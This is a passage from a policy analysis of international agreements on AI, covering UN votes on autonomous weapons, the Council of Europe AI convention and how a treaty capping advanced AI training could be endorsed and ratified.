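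The General Assembly has considered autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee approved resolutions with 164 votes in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. In October 2026 it approved another with 163 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The earlier resolutions mainly asked for reports and consultations. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the latest one called on states to negotiate an instrument, and the majority held despite this more demanding request.

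The opposition grew more important, however, when the United States, which had voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, voted against the one of 2025, alongside Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Despite four years of large majorities, Russia remained opposed and the United States withdrew its support.

The convention's parties held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a few weeks after the committee vote. Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of that year. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the outcome, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

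Officials and campaigners disagreed about how much this achieved. A News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it significant and said the path to a binding treaty was "still open". She had some reason to be pleased, because the experts' previous mandate was only to draw up elements of an instrument. The ICRC regretted that the conference had set no clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and urged states to find a way to deliver what the 163 had asked for.

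Those states could now move the talks to the Assembly, where one objector cannot stop them, or hold their own conference as Canada and Norway did. The 1996 test ban is an imperfect precedent for going to the Assembly, because its supporters had a finished text and the backing of all five recognised nuclear powers when they took it there. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have no agreed text, and their opponents include some of the countries most able to build the weapons. The new mandate also gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028.

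The 163 votes may also overstate support for moving the work to another forum. Several Western governments that voted for earlier resolutions said they still considered the Geneva convention the right place for it, because the main military powers belong to that convention. A treaty written elsewhere could be stronger and would probably come sooner, but it might bind few of the states that make the weapons.

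### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its members drafted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence between 2022 and 2024 with the European Union and eleven other states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. China, India and Russia did not take part, and neither did any African state. The Council's ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September without the UN General Assembly's approval.

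The convention requires parties to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It requires much less of them on the dangers that worried the Security Council in 2026. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each party must address the risks from private companies, but may do so by applying the convention's rules to them or by taking other measures. The convention sets no limits on how capable a model may be and provides for no inspectors.

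The convention enters into force about three months after it has five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed within a year. By September 2025, a year after the convention opened for signature, more than a dozen governments had signed but none had ratified. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had far more than five ratifications after its first year, even though it imposed much heavier obligations.

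The slow start is only weak evidence that the lack of Assembly approval hurt the convention. Only governments that had helped draft it could sign before it entered into force, so the early signatories needed little reassurance from the rest of the world. They may have had slow parliaments or other priorities.

The rules for joining differ more clearly from those of the weapons treaties, which opened to all states. A country that did not help draft the convention can join only once it is in force, and only if the Council's ministers invite that country with the unanimous consent of the parties. Governments in Africa and South Asia had no say in the text and have no right to join. The Assembly could still welcome the convention, but that would do little for states that must wait for an invitation.

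### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025. Fu told the Security Council in September 2026 that the organisation now existed there, and called it the first intergovernmental body for AI. Whether it was the first depends on how such a body is defined, since governments formed the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, though without a founding treaty. Fu said China would welcome more members.

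China's organisation has the same weakness as the Council of Europe's convention, since each grew out of one part of the world. China says that the organisation is open to all, which may appeal to developing countries that had no part in drafting the European convention. But one government proposed and hosts it, and Brewer thought that an organisation lends little legitimacy when one country appears to dominate it. The number of states that co-sponsored China's 2024 resolution, roughly 140, is a poor guide to how many will join, because co-sponsoring required nothing further of them.

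### What the votes can predict

The Assembly would very probably endorse a text on advanced AI that both the United States and China supported. Both countries backed the 2024 resolutions on AI, and no government asked for a vote on them. The leading powers also supported the main weapons treaties when those reached the Assembly.

American opposition alone would probably not defeat a text, as the vote on the panel showed. But the sponsors would need to avoid a split like the one in November. The Russian draft won 58 percent of the yes and no votes, enough for a simple majority. A text on advanced AI would need two thirds if the Assembly treated it as a recommendation on international peace and security, and 58 percent would fall short.

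The votes are much weaker evidence about ratification, because none of the resolutions would have required a government to admit inspectors, restrict its companies or pass a law. Far more states might vote for an AI treaty with such requirements than join it, as happened with the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The votes also do not show how states would react to a text written by a few governments. States disagreed about the panel's members, its mandate and the UN's authority, but no group of states had presented the Assembly with a finished agreement. Zambia might want money to take part in such talks, and Canada might accept a proposal it refused from Russia if another state sponsored it, but neither country has had to make that decision.

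American policy is the hardest to forecast. The United States sponsored an AI resolution, then voted against the UN's panel less than two years later, after a change of president. A treaty would take years to negotiate and ratify, so the administration that votes on it in the Assembly may not be the one that asks the Senate to approve it.

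## What the precedents imply for ratifying an agreement on advanced AI

Researchers rather than governments have written the most detailed drafts of a treaty limiting advanced AI. The drafts include rules for computer chips and inspections but little on how states would adopt and ratify the text. If the United States and China both backed a treaty, the General Assembly could probably commend it within a few months. Ratification could take years, and a limit on AI could be out of date before it took effect.

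### What the drafts propose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks, would probably lead to human extinction if companies built it with current methods. It has published two versions of a treaty to prevent this. Both would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computation. MIRI set this cap slightly below what developers were using in August 2025 to train models near the state of the art. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a declared facility open to inspectors.

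The two versions differ mainly in who would be in charge. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives every party one vote in a conference that sets policy and the budget. The permanent members of the Security Council hold five of the 15 seats on an executive council, and the conference elects the other ten. The council can approve an inspection by majority vote, so it could send inspectors to an American data centre even if the United States objected.

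The later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a council that starts with only the United States and China. Each can veto any decision, and together they fund the organisation and can amend the treaty for every party. Other states may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. Inspectors from both countries must approve any training run above 10²² operations before it begins. This version suits the two leading powers better, but it gives other states less say than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

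Neither version has an article on signature, ratification or entry into force, although both give parties 120 days from entry into force to move their chips into declared facilities. The earlier draft in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has an article that opens the treaty to all states for signature, requires ratification, allows accession and sets a 60-day wait before entry into force. But the draft leaves the creation of an international inspectorate to later negotiations, so states would ratify before they knew who would inspect them.

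Other proposals leave larger gaps. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would audit models above a set size, and governments would pause any that posed unacceptable risks. It concludes that the United States and China would have to be parties, but its recommendations do not cover voting, signature or entry into force.

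*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) concentrates on how an agreement should end. The proposed agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out when governments could safely relax the limits. If the parties failed to agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, whereas MIRI's drafts require 12 months' notice and make the departing state give up or disable its large chip clusters. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a large AI data centre, so parties would have time to respond if a state outside the agreement began to catch up. An easy exit might help a hesitant government to ratify, but the other parties would then be less able to rely on its promise.

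Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign. That leaves out Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are central to making advanced chips.

Villalobos and Maas argue in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that proposals for AI treaties often neglect treaty design. They favour a framework convention, which starts with general duties and adds detail in later agreements called protocols. Many framework conventions have achieved little, so Villalobos and Maas would include firm obligations from the start on matters where states already agree.

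### The same text by three routes

Suppose the United States and China agree on a treaty with ten other states that make chips or chip-making equipment, develop AI or host large data centres: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The treaty caps training runs, opens large data centres to inspectors and forbids parties to supply AI chips to states outside it. The other 181 members of the United Nations, including Russia, did not help draft it.

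The twelve could open the treaty for signature at once, ask the Assembly to commend it first, or ratify it themselves and then ask the Assembly to welcome it.

| | Open with no Assembly action | Commend before signature | Welcome after the main powers ratify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | None | 129 of 193 if all vote and two thirds is required; 97 for a simple majority | The same, but the treaty is in force even if the vote fails |
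| Who could demand changes | The 12 drafters | Also any state whose vote the sponsors need | The 12 drafters; others can seek only later amendments or side agreements |
| Likely delay before signature | None | One to seven months | None |
| Closest precedent | Antarctic Treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Limited Test Ban Treaty |

The estimated delay is based on the four main weapons treaties. The time from the last Geneva draft to the opening for signature was about one month for the nuclear test ban, under four months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, just over four for the chemical convention and six and a half for the biological one. The three treaties that have entered into force took much longer to do so, at 20 to 51 months.

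Under a two-thirds rule, the sponsors need two yes votes for every no vote. If the 57 states that opposed the Russian draft of November 2026 also voted against the agreement, the sponsors would need 114 yes votes, 35 more than Russia got. But most of those 57 would be unlikely to oppose a treaty that the United States had helped to write.

The greater risk would come from developing countries. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, and 65 no votes would defeat the resolution even if every other state voted yes. The group's members might ask for guaranteed access to AI chips, funding to attend meetings and seats on the council. In 1968 the superpowers responded to somewhat similar demands over nuclear technology by changing the treaty just before the vote, and the sponsors of an AI treaty could do the same.

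The provisions on the use of force in MIRI's drafts would probably attract more resistance than any of these questions. Both versions let parties use cyberattacks or military force, as a last resort, against any state trying to build superintelligence, including one that never joined. They rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would not accept that training an AI model amounts to one. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a state that has not consented to it. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement could leave such threats unstated, as similar agreements often do, and sponsors who wanted 129 votes would have good reason to do so.

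The drafters could avoid this bargaining by opening the treaty for signature without Assembly action, but they could not keep the subject out of the Assembly. Any member can propose a resolution, as Malaysia did against the Antarctic Treaty. A critical resolution would not stop an AI treaty from taking effect, but it would give a state that did not want to join a respectable reason to stay out.

If the main powers ratified first, other governments would know that the limits bound them. That assurance would be valuable because the United States has signed but not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and the Arms Trade Treaty. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, the closest precedent, gained members quickly, but the Assembly had already recommended such a ban, and an AI treaty that restricted data centres and chip purchases would place heavier obligations on most states.

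The drafters could seek a similar recommendation before they began. The Assembly might pass one without American support, but the recommendation would have little value if the United States then refused to negotiate.

### Which ratifications to require

The clause on entry into force could affect the treaty's fate more than the Assembly vote would. The drafters of the example treaty would have four main choices.

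| Condition | Advantage | Weakness | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 40 states | No single state can block the treaty | It could take effect without the United States or China | Mine Ban Treaty |
| All 12 drafters | No drafter has to accept limits before its rivals do | Any of the 12 can block it | Antarctic Treaty; nuclear test ban, with 44 states |
| The United States, China and any ten others | Both leaders must join, and the rest can replace one another | Either leader can block it | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
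| States with a set share of the world's AI computing power | It counts capacity instead of flags | Parties must agree on the figures | Paris Agreement on climate change |

The landmine treaty could take effect once any forty states had ratified it. This worked because a country that cleared its own mines benefited whatever its neighbours did. Forty states with few AI chips would benefit much less from limiting their own AI development while American and Chinese companies continued theirs.

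Naming every drafter has the opposite problem. If each named state independently has a 95 percent chance of ratifying within three years, the chance that all of them do so is 90 percent for two states, 54 percent for 12 and 10 percent for 44. The chances would not really be independent, since several of the twelve would probably follow the United States. But each additional named state adds a parliament that could reject the treaty and a government that could demand concessions for ratifying.

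Requiring only the United States and China to ratify before the agreement takes effect adds little risk, because each would almost certainly refuse to accept limits without the other. The drafters could also require ratification by a few essential suppliers, such as the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-making machines. If a supplier delayed, the states that had ratified could vote to bring the agreement into force without it, as the United States proposed for the nuclear test ban.

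A condition for entry into force based on computing power would follow the Paris Agreement, which needed 55 parties accounting for 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. It entered into force less than seven months after opening for signature. The Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty with a similar rule, took more than seven years from its adoption, because it could not enter into force without Russia's ratification once the United States refused to join. Companies and armed forces keep much of their computing capacity secret, so governments could dispute whether the parties to an AI agreement had reached the required share. An annex listing each state's agreed share on the day of signature would prevent such disputes, even if its figures were rough.

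### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it has no vote in the Assembly and cannot ratify a treaty kept by the UN Secretary-General. China would reject any text that listed Taiwan as a state. The drafters therefore could not add Taiwan to a list of states that must ratify.

Both of MIRI's drafts would copy the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects the plants under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, and Taiwan has declared that it considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is only a partial precedent for AI inspections, which would need a new commitment from Taiwan. The nuclear inspections continued a commitment that the government in Taipei had made in January 1970, when it ratified the treaty while still holding China's seat at the United Nations.

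Taiwan has also taken on new international commitments. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and takes part in managing Pacific tuna as a "fishing entity". China has tolerated both descriptions because neither implies statehood. China might be less flexible about advanced chips, which matter far more to its rivalry with the United States, or it might insist that its own ratification covered the island. Taiwan would not accept that, and inspectors would need its permission to enter its chip factories.

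The treaty could require inspection arrangements to cover every factory making AI chips above an agreed standard, wherever it is, without naming Taiwan or anyone else. The drafters could make this a condition for entry into force, since otherwise the largest source of new chips might be outside the inspection system when the treaty takes effect. They might also choose governments as depositaries, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, instead of the Secretary-General, who has to follow UN practice on Taiwan.

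### Ratification at home

If all 100 US senators vote, a treaty needs 67 in favour, so any 34 can defeat it. The chemical convention reached that threshold, but the nuclear test ban did not.

The Senate would object to each of MIRI's drafts for a different reason. The draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let other countries outvote the United States on inspections. The version by Scher and colleagues would give the United States a veto but place Chinese inspectors in American data centres, where they could refuse to approve a company's training run. Reports on each run would include all the training code and data, whereas the Senate, when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, would not let even chemical samples leave the country for analysis.

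The Senate might also refuse to let the president ratify until China had done so, and China might wait for the Senate. The two governments could solve this by depositing their ratifications on the same day, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1970.

Under American law, an executive agreement is an alternative to a treaty and binds the country internationally in the same way. Congress can approve one kind by an ordinary act or joint resolution, which takes a majority in each house, though ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. It approved a five-year agreement with the Soviet Union on missile launchers this way in 1972. American law requires either a treaty or legislation before the government accepts militarily significant limits on its armaments. Lawyers could argue over whether a commercial AI model counts as an armament,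 but a president who wanted a lasting agreement would be wise to involve Congress anyway.

The president can also make some agreements alone. This is fast, but such an agreement cannot give the government new powers over companies, and a later president can abandon it. In 2018, President Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Congress had never approved.

Such arrangements would suit the early steps in the staged plan that Scher and colleagues attach to their draft. The plan begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, followed by secure communication channels, confidential yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles one of these steps. Ratification would become a serious obstacle only later, when the plan introduces binding limits.

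Congress would probably have to pass a law to make companies comply, whichever way the United States joined the agreement. It passed such a law for the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1998, 18 months after ratification. Scher and colleagues note that the government might need to compensate owners if it took their chips. A ban on some AI research could also face a challenge under the constitutional right to free speech.

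In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, decides whether to ratify important treaties. It is very unlikely to defy the Communist Party's leaders, so a delay there usually reflects their policy. The government sent it the nuclear test ban treaty around 2000, and China has still not ratified it. Beijing could therefore be more confident of its own ratification than of Washington's, and might refuse to make burdensome changes until the US Senate had voted.

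The European Union might have to join alongside France, Germany and the Netherlands, because it already regulates the most capable AI models. A dispute over which powers belong to the EU could delay ratification by all three countries, as the Euratom question delayed ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Limits before entry into force

A long wait between signature and entry into force would give companies a reason to finish their largest models before the treaty took effect. Under MIRI's drafts, people could keep using models trained before then, and developers could continue training those models up to a lower cap of 10²³ operations. Signatories must not defeat a treaty's purpose while they wait to ratify, but lawyers could disagree about whether allowing one more large training run would do so.

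An agreement on advanced AI could apply its training cap provisionally from signature and leave inspections until it entered into force. When Syria joined the chemical convention in September 2013, it agreed to apply the treaty at once instead of waiting the usual 30 days. The Arms Trade Treaty lets governments apply its main restrictions on exports before it enters into force for them. But the American government could apply a training cap provisionally only as far as existing law allowed, and states could normally end provisional application.

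Governments could instead announce a moratorium, as several nuclear powers did on testing before the test ban treaty opened for signature. Those pauses were easier to trust than a pause on AI would be, because other countries could detect most nuclear explosions from a distance. It would be harder to tell whether a data centre was training a forbidden model or running a permitted one.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

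The number of parties would be a poor measure of an AI treaty's success in its early years. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. These rough guesses from 2025 suggest that ratification by the United States and China would matter more than the next hundred ratifications. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, almost every new member in a tense region gave its neighbours one less reason to seek nuclear weapons.

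Wider membership would become more important with time. The same researchers use an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, roughly an eightieth as much. Many more countries could then afford to train one, and companies could move to any country that had not joined. MIRI's drafts try to slow this trend by restricting research, but compliance with those restrictions would be even harder to verify than the use of chips.

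The same estimate shows how fast a fixed limit would weaken. If governments signed a treaty with a cap of 10²⁴ operations and it took 20 months to enter into force, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, a permitted model could by then match one that would have needed about six times as much computation at signature. After 35 months, as with the biological convention, the factor would be about 25. After 51 months, as with the chemical convention, it would be more than 100. These figures assume that progress continues at the same rate, which it may not.

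The drafts therefore let officials or parties revise the limit without amending the treaty. Miotti would have the parties review it at least once a year, and Scholefield and colleagues would leave revisions to the safety institutes. In both of MIRI's drafts, the head of the technical staff could change the limit immediately for 30 days, but the council would have to agree to keep the change after that. Some power of this kind seems necessary, but it changes what a government consents to when it ratifies. A parliament might approve a limit that affected none of its country's companies and later find that the council had lowered it. An Assembly vote for the original text would also be little evidence of whether states accepted the new limit.

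Private ownership further weakens the analogy. Governments own nuclear weapons and can order officials to give them up, but companies own the leading AI models and can lobby against ratification, sue over the rules or move some of their work abroad. The chemical convention is the closest precedent because its inspectors visit private factories. But most chemical companies lost little when governments banned poison gas, whereas a cap on training would restrict the main product of the leading AI companies. AI companies also have trade secrets to protect, a concern the United States raised when it rejected inspections for the biological convention in 2001.

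Some companies might accept a limit that bound all their competitors. Finke reports that at the World Economic Forum in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. They risked little by saying so, and their companies might still oppose a particular text.

The supply of chips would give the drafters of an AI agreement more influence than the drafters of most weapons treaties had. Under MIRI's drafts, only parties could own large numbers of AI chips, and few countries can make advanced ones. Staying out would harm a modern economy far more than losing access to the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts. If every major supplier joined, this pressure might bring in most other states without the Assembly's help. But ratifications made under such pressure would be weak evidence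 that those states thought the treaty fair, and the pressure would encourage the remaining states to develop their own chips.

### Would endorsement be worth seeking?

The strongest reason to seek endorsement is that the treaty would restrict countries that had no part in writing it. They would have to admit inspectors and depend on a few governments for chips. A large vote that included known critics of those governments could reassure these countries. The vote might also support compliance. Finke assumes that parties could not shut down one another's chips remotely, and concludes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If that is right, breaking a promise made before nearly every government in the world could hurt them more. However, the Soviet Union made such a promise in the biological convention and violated it.

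Opponents could reply that seeking the Assembly's endorsement might lose the support of the United States, without which the treaty would be almost useless. The Trump administration has rejected any global control of AI, and the Assembly's approval did not help the nuclear test ban in the Senate. Some senators might even count an endorsement against the treaty.

But a vote to commend a treaty gives the United Nations no control over it, and earlier American governments sought such votes for the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties. The council in the draft by Scher and colleagues would answer to Washington and Beijing, not the Assembly. That might satisfy an administration that objected only to losing authority. But in February 2026 the United States voted against a scientific panel with no power over any government, so its objections seem to go further. If they persist, it would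 be safer to have the Assembly welcome the treaty after the main powers have ratified it than to seek its endorsement first.

Another worry is that states would trade their votes for changes that weakened the text. The precedents are fairly reassuring for the drafters. The superpowers gave up little of substance in New York in 1968, and the sponsors of the test ban accepted no changes in 1996. But if the drafters refuse every serious request, other states have less reason to regard the treaty as their own.

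The drafters could grant some requests without weakening the limits much, such as paying for poorer countries to attend meetings, promising access to chips for permitted uses or adding elected seats to the council. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and the sharing of benefits the most promising incentives for joining. Exempting one country's data centres would be much more damaging, because companies could move their training there. The drafters would do better to invite comments from regional groups before settling the text, because a bargain between the United States and China would be harder to renegotiate afterwards.

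The delay matters less in ordinary circumstances. Governments could use the months before the vote to prepare the laws needed for ratification, and the drafters could agree to respect the cap in the meantime. After a serious AI accident, even a few months might seem too long. The Security Council could then impose temporary rules on every state at once, as it did on weapons trafficking in 2004, but Russia or any other permanent member could veto them.

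A framework convention could separate the two tasks. The Assembly would endorse a broad convention on safety, incident reporting and access to AI, while the United States, China and the other capable states ratified a protocol limiting training. The ozone treaties developed similarly, with a general convention in 1985 and binding limits in 1987. The danger is that nearly every state would join the convention but the protocol would never follow. Finke points out that AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did, and would set the restrictions first and the conditions for lifting them later.
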